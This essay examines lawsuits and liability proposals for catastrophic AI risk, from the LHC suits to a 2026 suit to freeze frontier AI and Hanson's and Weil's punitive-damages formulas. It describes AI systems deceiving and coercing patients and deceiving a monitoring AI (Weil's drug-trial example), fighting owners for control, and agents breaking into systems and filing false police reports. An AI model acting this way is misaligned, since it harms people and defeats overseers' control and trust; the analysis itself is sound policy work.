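### The suit to stop the Large Hadron Collider

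Claimants who cannot get money for a risk may ask for an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Courts can sometimes grant one before any harm occurs. A judge normally has to find that money would not be an adequate remedy, which is easier to show when the harm is extinction because no one would be left to compensate.

The hard part of getting an injunction before trial is showing that the harm is likely. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the claimant must show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible. A claimant who proved a 1 in a million risk of extinction would fall far short of that standard.

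A suit over the Large Hadron Collider put such a claim before an American court. The collider is a machine near Geneva in which CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, smashes protons together. In March 2008, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii to delay its start-up. They feared the collisions might create a black hole or other exotic object that would destroy the Earth. They had no lawyer, and Sancho described himself as a leading researcher in "Time Theory". The law professor Eric Johnson analyses the case in *The Black Hole Case* (2009).

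The plaintiffs relied on an environmental statute that requires American agencies to study the effects of major federal actions. As Johnson describes it, Judge Helen Gillmor handled the case conscientiously and accepted that it reflected a disagreement among scientists. But she dismissed it in September 2008 for lack of jurisdiction. The United States had contributed $531 million to the collider, less than a tenth of its nearly $6 billion cost, and had no control over it, so there was no major federal action to review.

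In 2010, when the collider was already running, a federal appeals court agreed that the case could not go ahead, but it based its decision on a lack of standing. It held that a speculative fear of future harm was not an injury. The court also could not have prevented the harm, because the American government did not control the collider and nobody had properly served CERN with the suit.

In a parallel suit in Germany, a woman tried to make the German government use its membership of CERN to prevent the Large Hadron Collider from running at full power. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected her complaint in 2010 because she had not coherently explained how the damage would come about. The judges said that the size of the feared harm, the destruction of the Earth, did not excuse her from explaining this.

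If judges simply multiplied a harm by its probability, anyone with a frightening enough theory could stop almost anything. Suppose a judge valued extinction at $80 quadrillion and counted the collider's whole cost as the loss from a permanent halt. The judge would have to stop the collider unless the risk of extinction was below about 1 in 13 million. No judge can tell 1 in 13 million from 1 in 13 billion by listening to physicists, and the chance that an expert safety analysis contains some mistake is much higher than either figure.

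Johnson thinks courts can do better than dismiss such cases without looking at the danger. A judge who can't check the physics can still examine the people and the organisation vouching for it. The judge can ask how settled their theory is, whether they have had to change their safety argument before, whether their community discourages dissent, and whether those who assess the risk depend on the project for their careers. CERN would have shown some weaknesses under this examination. Physicists had earlier said that the collider lacked the energy to make black holes, but from 2001 some theories implied that it could. The safety case then relied on the prediction that such black holes would evaporate at once, which nobody had observed. In 2008 physicists added an argument from dense stars, which have survived collisions with cosmic rays for billions of years. Most of the experts who wrote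 CERN's safety report that year worked at CERN.

A judge could use these questions to assess how far to trust a safety claim. They would not give a probability, so the judge would still have to decide how much doubt justifies stopping a project.

### The November 2026 suit against AI developers

In 2025 a Hawaii resident asked a federal court to keep ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI could demonstrate the safety measures it had itself called for. As he explains in *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, the company replied that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president.

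A much larger attempt followed on 12 November 2026, when four nonprofits (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the nonprofits want two court orders. One would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best on the day of filing. The other would stop them from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable AI.

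They are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful or unfair business practices. A private group cannot collect damages under it, but these plaintiffs want none. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they call unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems
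- trying to create AI that matches human intelligence across the board, or far exceeds it
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that can slip out of their developers' control

The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning an interference with the health, safety or property of the community at large. In California, a private person can normally sue over a public nuisance only if it has injured them in some special way. The plaintiffs may avoid having to show such an injury by basing an Unfair Competition Law claim on the nuisance. They also cite a California law that, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026), bars a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously.

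The choice of a state court matters because federal standing rules do not bind state courts. But since 2004 the Unfair Competition Law has required private claimants to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. Human extinction has not happened, so the plaintiffs cannot claim losses from it. Instead, they say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the harms the companies threaten, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

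California law gives them some support. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court ruled in a case brought by a medical association whose staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to an insurer's policy. It held that an organisation can meet the test by diverting resources to counter a threat to its mission, as long as it was not just preparing to sue. Federal law is much stricter. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held that an organisation cannot gain standing simply by spending money.

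This argument could work better for some of the four plaintiffs than others. Heat Initiative campaigns for children's safety online and can say that frontier AI pulled it away from other work. The Alliance for Secure AI exists to counter the risks of AI, so it is harder to see what it diverted resources from. One plaintiff with standing may be enough for the case to continue.

The plaintiffs also have stronger facts than Wagner and Sancho did. CERN denied that its machine was dangerous, whereas AI executives have said repeatedly that their technology might be. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be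 unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident, which supports the argument that money would be no remedy. Some harm has already happened. The plaintiffs describe AI agents breaking into another company's systems in July 2026, accessing an Australian government health database, and sending a false report to the Philadelphia police.

But those incidents injured other people, and they were far smaller than the catastrophes the orders are meant to prevent. Amodei's 25% is also a guess about AI as a whole, so it doesn't show how likely the next model from any one company is to cause a disaster. An order against five developers would not stop others, including those abroad, so the judge might ask how much it would reduce the risk.

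Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence of safety problems increasingly persuasive but the case for the particular injunction the plaintiffs seek considerably harder to make. He objects that they tend to treat an incomplete understanding of AI systems as an inability to control them. Aircraft and medicines are not fully predictable either, and society permits them because it can test, limit and monitor their risks.

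That comparison helps the companies only if their controls are good enough, which the plaintiffs dispute. The scope of the order is a bigger weakness, because it would stop every more capable system, whatever its developer could show about its safety. The plaintiffs invoke, among other public policies, California's policy of promoting the safe development of frontier AI, and the companies can answer that this policy assumes development will continue. California judges may also decline to grant orders under the Unfair Competition Law that would make them decide complex economic policy. A narrower order that barred release until a developer met a stated test would be easier to defend, though someone would first have to write that test.

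No court had ruled on the suit by 13 November, and no defendant had filed a response, according to Bot Mutiny.

State governments are asking for similar orders, and they generally don't have to show that they lost money. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June and asked the judge in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October to prevent it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

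Florida's request was still pending in mid-November. After Florida filed it, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until they had additional safeguards. The request may have contributed to that decision, and so affected the company's behaviour without a ruling, but the timing alone does not prove this.

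## How writers on existential risk frame the question of who pays

The question of who will pay for an AI catastrophe can mean who will bear the loss, or who will have to give up money for having taken the risk. Suppose a factory fire burns down the house next door. If the neighbour sues and wins, the factory pays and its owners bear the loss instead of her. If the government only fines the factory, the factory pays but the neighbour still bears the loss of her house.

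If humanity went extinct, everyone would bear the loss, and no law could shift it. A developer could pay for taking the risk only before the extinction, while it had money and someone could collect it.

Who receives the money matters less than whether the developer has to pay it. A developer that expects to lose $1 billion has the same reason for caution whether the money goes to victims, goes to the treasury or is destroyed. In *Foom Liability* (2023), the economist Robin Hanson proposed extra damages for certain AI accidents. He added a year later that much of the money should go to "a much more diffuse recipient" than the people harmed.

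For scholars who think tort law exists to repair a wrong between two people, such as Goldberg and Zipursky, liability would require a particular person whom the developer had injured, as well as a developer to pay her. Weil told Filan that he prefers "law and economics", the view that legal rules should be judged by their effect on total welfare, but that this is not the dominant view of tort law. Judges who see tort as repair may therefore be reluctant to charge a developer for deaths that haven't happened, even if they accept the economic argument.

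### Why liability adds nothing at extinction

Liability can only take what a disaster has left of a company's value. If the company would still be worth R afterwards and the court awards damages of D, the law adds a loss of D or R, whichever is smaller. Here are some invented figures for a company worth $100 billion, with damages of $10 million a life:

| Disaster | Company's value afterwards if nobody sues | Damages | What liability takes |
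|---|---|---|---|
| 100 deaths | $90 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 10,000 deaths | $40 billion | $100 billion | $40 billion |
| 1 million deaths | $5 billion | $10 trillion | $5 billion |
| Extinction | $0 | $80 quadrillion | $0 |

In this example, liability adds most to the owners' losses in a medium-sized disaster and nothing in an extinction. Raising the damages in the last row would have no effect, nor would strict liability or a law that let anyone sue.

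This can also affect which precautions a company buys. Suppose it is considering two safety measures that cost $50 million each. One removes a 10% chance of an accident that kills 100 people, which saves the company $100 million in expected damages. The other removes a 1 in a million chance of extinction, which is worth $80 billion to everyone alive but saves the company nothing in damages. Liability gives the company a reason to buy only the first, unless the second also prevents accidents that leave someone able to sue.

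### Weil's gamble

Weil sees the risk of an AI catastrophe as an externality. In his example from the AXRP interview, releasing a system gives a developer a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a 1 in a million chance of destroying the world. The developer's expected gain is $50 billion. At $10 million a life, the expected loss to the 8 billion people alive is $80 billion. If the profit is the only benefit, the release leaves the world $30 billion worse off on average, but the developer goes ahead because it expects to gain.

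The margin is small, because the release would break even at a risk of about 1 in 1.6 million, and nobody can distinguish that from 1 in a million. The example also leaves out future generations and benefits to anyone but the developer, which could shift the result in either direction. The point about incentives still holds, because the developer has a financial reason to release the system whether or not the release benefits the world overall.

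### Do developers misjudge the risk?

Filan objected that extinction would also be very bad for the people who run AI companies. If they take the risk anyway, they may have underestimated it, and better incentives won't help people who don't believe the danger exists. Weil replied that the loss to them is orders of magnitude smaller than the loss to the world.

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If a company of that size took Weil's gamble and counted each employee's life at $10 million, the expected loss to its staff would look like this:

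| Chance of extinction | Expected loss to everyone alive | Expected loss to the staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $80 billion | $53,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $80 trillion | $53 million |
| 1 in 10 | $8 quadrillion | $5.3 billion |

At a risk of 1 in a million, the employees' fear for their own lives is worth almost nothing compared with an expected profit of $50 billion. The last row is misleading because people don't value a large chance of death at a fixed rate. The Harvard Crimson reported that the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner thought most of us would want perhaps many billions of dollars to play one round of Russian roulette. If the 5,300 employees shared the $50 billion equally, they would get about $9 million each, which few people would accept for a 1 in 10 chance that they and everyone they know would die.

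This suggests that Weil is right about small risks and Filan about large ones. A developer that knowingly took a 10% risk of extinction for profit would be behaving very strangely, so one that takes such a risk probably doesn't believe the figure.

Some AI company employees say they believe AI could cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. His colleague Samuel Marks, speaking for himself, gave commercial pressure as one reason companies continue developing AI.

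When Filan mentioned people with risk estimates above 10%, Weil asked whether they meant one specific system. Hubinger says the risk from current models is low. If developers made 100 releases, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction, the total risk would be about 9.5%. This may partly explain how someone could be alarmed by the total and still find each release easy to approve. Even for a single release, the expected loss is $53 million to the staff and $80 trillion to everyone, so nearly all of the loss is an externality.

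Competition between AI companies is also part of the framing. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said AI companies are "locked in a race" and that Anthropic believes nobody else will act responsibly. Gulf News' *AI researchers warn superintelligence could threaten humanity* also reports that Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop developing its models if it could not control their risks, arguing that less cautious rivals would take over.

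Suppose a company thinks the risk of extinction is 10% if it stays out of the race and 9% if it joins. By that estimate, joining makes its staff slightly safer and earns them a great deal of money. The company can reach this conclusion without ignoring the danger to others or underestimating the total risk. But it may be wrong to think it is more careful than its competitors, and each of them can reason the same way. If they are all wrong, they all join and the risk goes up. Liability would help if it slowed all of them at once, but if a rule applied to only some of them, the argument for racing would still hold.

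Weil accepts that liability alone would do little to change the behaviour of people who think the risk is negligible, citing Yann LeCun, then at Meta, as an example. He would therefore require insurance, so that a developer that thought its system was safe would have to convince an insurer, which has a professional interest in not underestimating losses. Filan wondered whether insurers would know any better than developers what to avoid. Weil replied that if a system looked safe on all the evidence anyone could have had, no policy short of an outright ban would prevent the disaster.

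Even a well-informed insurer would have no financial reason to worry about extinction. If it had sold $10 billion of cover, it would owe $10 billion after an accident that killed 1,000 people and nothing after one that killed everyone. It would try to prevent the accidents it might have to pay for, which would reduce the risk of extinction only where those accidents and extinction share causes.

Peter McCluskey, an investor who blogs about AI, thinks this may be enough to make insurance useful. He worries more about an overconfident company whose insurer would see a 5% chance of a minor war where he would see a 5% chance of extinction. He isn't very worried that a leading company will train a system it believes has a 5% chance of killing everyone. The overconfident company might ignore his warnings but still respond to the price of the policy.

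### From cost-benefit analysis to criminal liability

Posner's *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) starts from how much society should spend to avoid disasters, which makes the public the main payer. In *The Big One*, Parson (2007) explains that Posner applied cost-benefit analysis to asteroids, particle accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism. Posner set superintelligent machines aside because he thought they were decades away. Peter McCluskey (2005), in a review also called *Catastrophe*, praised Posner's argument that people do too little about such risks but was disappointed by how little he wrote about AI.

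One of Posner's cases was a collider at Brookhaven, which some people feared could turn the Earth into a small ball of exotic matter. The estimates Parson reports for the maximum risk include 1 in 500,000 and 1 in 500 million. With today's population and $10 million a life, the first gives an expected loss of $160 billion and the second $160 million. Since the federal government paid for the machine, making the laboratory liable would mostly have moved public money around. An AI company has private owners who keep the profits, so it matters more whether they or the public pay for the risk.

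Posner also noticed that people have trouble grasping tiny probabilities and would often ask for no compensation for bearing them. Most people would never ask for their $10 for a 1 in a million risk of extinction, which weakens the hope that public pressure will make developers pay.

Parson was persuaded by the case for taking these risks more seriously but thought Posner had developed his framework thinly and applied it unevenly. *Posner's Catastrophes, and Ours* (2006), a libertarian review in Mises Daily, described the book as an attempt to frighten people into accepting bigger government.

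Hanson's proposal was partly an attempt to keep policy from depending on anyone's estimate of the risk, including his own. He was less worried than many about "foom", in which an AI improves itself very quickly, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Extra damages for near misses would give developers a strong incentive to prevent foom if near misses were common, and would cost them little if none happened. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, said he could see the scheme helping if it were enforced worldwide.

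Even if the risk is low, Hanson's scheme would cost developers something, because he also wanted them to carry insurance, which they would have to buy before anyone knew whether near misses would occur. McCluskey at first thought the scheme amounted to a near-total ban on building AI as capable as humans. On reflection he preferred it to a ban or a pause, partly because he thought insurers would study the risks more carefully than politicians would.

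He still had low expectations. Assuming some international agreement on the rules, he gave a 55% chance that they would work as a leaky ban, with start-ups finding ways around the insurance requirement, and a 20% chance that companies would continue at full speed. He gave only a 5% chance of an important safety benefit, but thought that chance was worth having. He makes clear that these are guesses, but they show that someone can support the idea while thinking it very unlikely to solve the problem.

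The physicist Anthony Aguirre would welcome something close to the ban that McCluskey first saw. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes strict liability for systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, and would let claimants recover from any of the companies responsible. Developers could avoid strict liability by showing that a system lacked one of those properties or was safe enough. He hopes that most would hold off on building systems with all three until they could control them. He also wants executives to be personally liable, in some cases criminally, because he expects lawsuits to take years and end in fines too small to matter to these companies.

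Personal liability would help with a disaster that bankrupted the company but left the courts working, since an executive can go to prison however little money the company has. It adds nothing in the case of extinction, because no one would be left to punish. To affect that risk directly, the law would have to make it an offence to run the dangerous system, whether or not it had hurt anyone yet. Aguirre also wants judges to be able to order a halt, and he would add regulation and hard limits on computing power.

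Critics within the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk, have argued against strict liability. They think it is unfair to make developers pay even when they were careful, and they doubt that AI is comparable to dynamite, whose dangers everyone accepts. They gave strict liability less than a 15% chance of political success and would prefer to keep fault-based liability but require developers to prove they weren't at fault.

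The argument from fairness is incomplete, because an innocent victim who can't recover from the developer bears the loss herself, which doesn't seem fairer. The critics are more convincing when they say that somebody has to turn good safety practices into definite legal duties. A regulator could enforce such duties before any disaster, though enforcement would then no longer depend on anyone suing for damages.

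### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic published the prospectus for its share sale on 26 October 2026. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company warns in it that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people within the company share this concern. Almost no company had given investors such a warning before.

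The warning appears among 93 pages of "risk factors", things that could hurt the shareholders' investment. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the company's concern that a serious incident involving any frontier AI, even a competitor's, could bring public backlash and regulation that "could adversely affect our business". An analyst similarly told the Los Angeles Times, in *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), that the more immediate issue was whether misbehaving models would stop the company from growing.

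Reading too much into this wording would be unfair, since American law requires companies to tell investors about risks to their investment. The disclosure also helps to protect Anthropic if shareholders later say it misled them. But it does nothing for people who own no shares. Unlike investors, they cannot demand a lower share price in return for the risk or avoid it by refusing to buy.

Investors also have little reason to demand a lower price because of the risk of extinction. Mowshowitz, who complains that Anthropic's prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly, points out that if AI kills everyone, "the stock and the bond perform identically". Both would be worthless, so an investor choosing between Anthropic shares and a government bond can ignore extinction unless buying the shares makes it more likely.

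Anthropic's spending on safety raises a similar problem. Reuters reported in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) that the company described the returns on this spending as unclear in its prospectus. Anthropic had said earlier that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. Shareholders pay for that computing power, but if some of the work lowers the risk of extinction, nearly all the benefit goes to people outside the company.

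## Punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been worse

A developer that would never pay for a catastrophe may first have to pay for a near miss, an accident small enough to compensate but caused by a fault that could have led to a catastrophe. Hanson and Weil both want courts to award punitive damages in such cases, charging the developer for the catastrophe it risked.

### Why damages might exceed the harm

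Suppose each leak from a factory does $10 million of harm, but the victims can trace only one leak in four. If the factory pays $10 million for each leak they trace, it pays $2.5 million per leak on average, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that to prevent one. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, give the standard economic answer. If a harm is h and the chance that the injurer has to pay for it is p, total damages should be

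h / p

For the factory, this comes to $40 million, made up of $10 million in compensation and $30 million in punitive damages. Since the factory pays for only one leak in four, it pays an average of $10 million per leak, which equals the harm each leak causes.

On this view, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages only when the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability, regardless of how badly it behaved or how wealthy it is. Calandrillo (2012) argues that courts should therefore award them even for conduct that was not egregious, if the defendant has escaped liability before. He also warns that enormous awards for merely offensive conduct can deter too much and raise prices.

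The rule as it stands does not cover extinction. Nobody will ever pay damages for extinction, so p is zero, and the rule cannot divide by it. The victims of a near miss may all know whom to sue, in which case p is one and the rule gives them no punitive damages. Hanson and Weil therefore need a further step, which is to charge for possible extinction in a lawsuit over a near miss.

Suppose a fault in an AI system has a 1% chance of causing a $50 million accident and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe that would leave nobody able to collect. The expected harm is $500,000 from the accident and $10 million from the catastrophe. Because only the accident can lead to an award, the court must award $1.05 billion when it happens for the developer's expected payment to equal the total expected harm of $10.5 million. Of that award, $50 million is compensation and $1 billion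 is punitive damages.

### Hanson's checklist

*Foom Liability* sets the damages, D, by a fixed formula:

D = (M + H) × F^N

H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed sum greater than zero, and F is a multiplier greater than one. N is the number of the following conditions that helped to cause the harm:

- the AI was improving itself
- it was acting as an agent
- it had a wide scope of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
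- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole property from people other than its owners

These are features of the "foom" scenario that Hanson wants to prevent, so an accident that meets more of them came closer to it. He left the values of M and F open. If M is $10 million and the accident does $5 million of harm, the damages are:

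| Conditions met | Damages if F = 2 | Damages if F = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $15 million | $15 million |
| 2 | $60 million | $135 million |
| 4 | $240 million | $1.2 billion |
| 6 | $960 million | $10.9 billion |
| 8 | $3.8 billion | $98 billion |

Because of M, a developer would owe a lot even for an accident that happened to do little harm. With F at 3 and four conditions met, the developer would pay about $810 million for an accident that did $1,000 of harm.

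Hanson suggested that people who accepted the general idea could then argue about M and F. But that argument would revive much of the disagreement about risk that he hoped to avoid. Someone who thinks foom is very unlikely even after a near miss will want a low F, and the table shows how much the damages depend on F.

In a later note about who should receive the money, Hanson says the victims should get "not much more than D". Since D is the whole award, he presumably meant H. In the example with four conditions and F at 3, the victims would then share a little over $5 million, and the other $1.2 billion would go to a much wider group. This would avoid giving people a reason to get hurt by an AI. Weil similarly suggests paying part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund, which he thinks would require legislation.

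### Weil's formula

Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, starts from the size of the risk the developer took. Each claimant's punitive damages, S, are

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

where N no longer means what it does in Hanson's formula:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | The total expected harm from the defendant's conduct for which nobody could collect an award |
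| CP | This claimant's compensatory damages |
| CT | The total expected harm from the same conduct for which people could collect |
| EP | The elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to this claimant's injury |
| EA | The average elasticity across all the compensable injuries |

The elasticities measure how much precautions against an injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk. If precautions that halve the expected harm to a claimant also halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1. If they reduce the uninsurable risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.

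In Weil's example, a company has an AI system run a clinical trial of a risky new drug. When the system can't recruit enough patients honestly, it deceives and coerces patients into taking part instead of reporting the problem to the people overseeing it. In the version Weil published in Lawfare, it also deceives a weaker but more trusted AI that is supposed to monitor it. The drug makes some patients seriously ill, and they sue.

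The company can withdraw the system, and the patients can collect compensation. Perhaps the system had narrow goals, or didn't understand its situation well enough to do anything worse. But the company presumably thought the system was well-behaved when deploying it, so it could hardly have been sure that any misbehaviour would be this limited.

Suppose that deploying the system carried a 1 in a million chance of human extinction. If each of 8 billion lives is valued at $10 million, N is $80 billion. Suppose also that the patients receive $400 million in compensation, of which one patient receives $2 million, or 0.5%. If her injury is typical, she also receives 0.5% of N, or $400 million, in punitive damages.

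Now suppose her injury came from a simple software bug that mislabelled her dose. Fixing such bugs would do little to prevent a catastrophe. If her elasticity is only 0.2 times the average, her punitive damages fall to $80 million.

### When the shares add up to the whole risk

If the claimants' punitive damages are to come to exactly N in total, their compensation must add up to CT, and EA must be an average weighted by compensation. Here the two kinds of patient each have half of the $400 million:

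| Patients | Compensation | Elasticity | Relative to the average of 0.5 | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived or coerced | $200 million | 0.9 | 1.8 | $72 billion |
| Given mislabelled doses | $200 million | 0.1 | 0.2 | $8 billion |
| Total | $400 million | | | $80 billion |

If $100 million of the compensation went to the deceived patients and $300 million to the others, the weighted average would be 0.3. A court that mistakenly used the plain average of 0.5 would award only $48 billion in total.

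CT has a more serious problem. Weil defines it as expected harm, but he also says a court would only have to estimate how much compensable harm the system had done, since the company would presumably have withdrawn it. The two amounts can be very different. If the trial had only a 10% chance of going wrong in this way, and no other compensable accident was possible, the expected compensable harm was $40 million, not $400 million.

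Deterrence requires dividing by the expected harm rather than the actual harm, for the same reason that Polinsky and Shavell divide by p. Dividing by the actual harm gives total punitive damages of $80 billion, but the developer had only a 10% chance of having to pay them. When it deployed the system, it therefore expected to pay $8 billion for an $80 billion risk. Dividing by the expected harm makes every award ten times larger, which raises the total to $800 billion and the expected payment to $80 billion.

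Very few companies could pay $80 billion, and none could be relied on to pay $800 billion. The punitive damages can therefore be impossible to collect, which is the problem they were meant to solve. Trout estimates that insurance will cover at most $20 billion. That would cover N only for extinction risks up to 1 in 4 million, even if a near miss were certain. Weil acknowledged to Filan that if a near miss revealed a 50% chance of catastrophe, the award would be too big.

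The scheme is better suited to small risks. It is still useful there, because fear for their own lives does almost nothing to deter staff from taking a small risk for profit.

### A checklist or an estimate

Weil told Filan that Hanson wanted a fixed formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil doubts the formula would limit their discretion much, because many of its conditions are matters of degree. For example, a system might be "sorta kinda self-improving".

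The drug trial shows how much could depend on this. The AI was clearly acting as an agent and deceiving people. Whether it had a wide scope of tasks and whether its owner monitored it negligently are open to argument. With $400 million of harm, M at $10 million and F at 3, Hanson's formula gives:

| Conditions the jury finds | Damages |
|---|---|
| 2 | $3.7 billion |
| 3 | $11 billion |
| 4 | $33 billion |

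Hanson's checklist limits discretion, though less than it first appears to, since two debatable findings multiply the damages by nine. Weil's formula leaves even more discretion. If one expert puts the risk of extinction at 1 in a million and another at 1 in 100 million, N is $80 billion by the first estimate and $800 million by the second.

Weil has a stronger case on accuracy. Hanson's conditions all count equally, so stealing property raises the damages as much as fighting the owners for control. His formula also multiplies the actual harm. With four conditions met and F at 3, every dollar of harm the developer avoids saves it $81, even if the chance of extinction stays the same. Under Weil's formula, making ordinary accidents less harmful reduces compensation but leaves the expected punitive damages unchanged. The developer can reduce those only by reducing N or by eliminating compensable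 accidents altogether.

The checklist also covers only foom, the kind of catastrophe Hanson designed it for. A model that helped a terrorist make a pathogen might meet just one or two of the conditions, because it did what its user asked and never resisted anyone. A legislature worried about misuse would need a different list.

As a compromise, Filan suggested spending a year designing a checklist that would roughly reproduce the results of Weil's formula. Weil liked the idea, and said a legislature could write such a formula into a statute and make juries follow it, whereas judges were unlikely to impose one themselves. He didn't think anyone yet knew how to design a good enough version. If someone did, developers could estimate in advance what a near miss would cost them, which would help with both deterrence and the constitutional objections.

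### Malice or recklessness

American courts do not normally award punitive damages for ordinary carelessness. Under the traditional rule, according to an article published by the Cato Institute, the defendant must have done wrong deliberately and outrageously, or consciously disregarded other people's interests. One definition of recklessness quoted in the article requires knowing that harm is substantially certain. In the interview with Filan, Weil compared the standard to gross negligence, meaning conduct so bad that "even a normal unreasonable person wouldn't have done it".

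A developer that tested its system thoroughly and released it with a 1 in a million chance of disaster would not come close to meeting this standard. A developer whose own staff had put the risk at 10% might meet it, but the punitive damages would then be far more than it could pay. So current law would tend to rule out punitive damages for small risks, where a court might be able to collect them.

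Weil wants courts to award punitive damages without requiring malice, even where the developer was not negligent. He argues that compensation can be too low to deter people whether or not anyone acted maliciously. If only 1 victim in 10,000 sues, for example, the injurer pays far too little, whatever its motives.

That is persuasive if punitive damages are meant only to deter. Many lawyers think punitive damages also express society's disapproval, so punishing a careful company seems wrong to them. Weil's version is a charge for risk and doesn't depend on blame, so a different name might make it easier to accept.

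Courts also couldn't easily drop the malice requirement for AI alone, because they would be dropping it for other torts too. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil contrasts this with strict liability, which courts can extend to one dangerous activity at a time. He told Filan that the wider effects might be small, because regulation already displaces tort law in many other areas with catastrophic risks, such as nuclear power. But that reasoning doesn't apply to everyday cases in which some victims never sue, which are the cases Polinsky and Shavell had in mind.

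### The Supreme Court's limits on the amount

Even if a state allowed such awards, the federal Constitution would limit their size. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from taking property without due process of law, and the Supreme Court reads this as a ban on "grossly excessive" punitive damages.

The first modern award to fail this test was in *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore* (1996). An Alabama doctor discovered that BMW had repainted his new $40,000 car, at a cost of about $600, without telling him. The jury put his loss at $4,000 and added $4 million in punitive damages. His lawyers got that figure by multiplying $4,000 by the roughly 1,000 repainted cars BMW had sold as new across the country. Alabama's highest court cut the award to $2 million, still 500 times his loss, and the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the reduced award.

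The Court said that a defendant must have fair notice of how severe a penalty may be. It told judges to consider three things:

- how reprehensible the conduct was
- how the award compares with the harm, or potential harm, to the claimant
- how it compares with the civil penalties for similar conduct

The U.S. Supreme Court was stricter about the second of these in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003). Curtis Campbell had caused a fatal crash while overtaking six vans. His insurer refused to settle the claims for the $50,000 his policy covered, assured him that his assets were safe, and lost at trial. Its lawyer then told the Campbells they might want to put for-sale signs on their property. They sued the insurer and won $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages.

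The Court overturned the award. It said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and that where compensation is substantial the limit may be as low as one to one. For the drug trial, with $400 million in compensation, this would leave very little of Weil's $80 billion:

| Ratio of punitive damages to compensation | Punitive damages | Share of N |
|---|---|---|
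| 200 to 1 (Weil's formula) | $80 billion | 100% |
| 9 to 1 | $3.6 billion | 4.5% |
| 1 to 1 | $400 million | 0.5% |

Weil's own numbers in Lawfare give the same ratio. He imagines 100 patients who each suffer $100,000 of harm and a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected catastrophic harm is $2 billion, so each patient would receive $20 million in punitive damages, 200 times the compensation.

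*State Farm* is a bad precedent for him for another reason. Utah's highest court had defended the $145 million award partly by arguing that the insurer would be punished in at most 1 of every 50,000 cases. This is Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning, and their rule would have justified total damages of $50 billion. The Supreme Court replied that the argument had little to do with the harm to the Campbells. Polinsky was among those who had filed a brief asking the Court to overturn the award.

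The limits are not absolute. The Supreme Court has refused to set a fixed ratio of punitive to actual damages, and it said in *BMW* that a higher ratio may be justified if an injury is hard to detect. It has also counted harm that never happened. In a 1993 case, *TXO*, it upheld a $10 million punitive award on $19,000 of actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme would have cost the victim millions if it had succeeded.

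But the potential victim in *TXO* was the claimant. In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), a smoker's widow had won about $800,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. According to JD Supra, a court may likewise weigh only the potential harm to the claimant.

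Nearly all of N is potential harm to other people. The patient with the $2 million injury could argue that the AI might also have killed her. Even if a court counted the full $10 million value of her life, her $400 million in punitive damages would be 40 times that amount.

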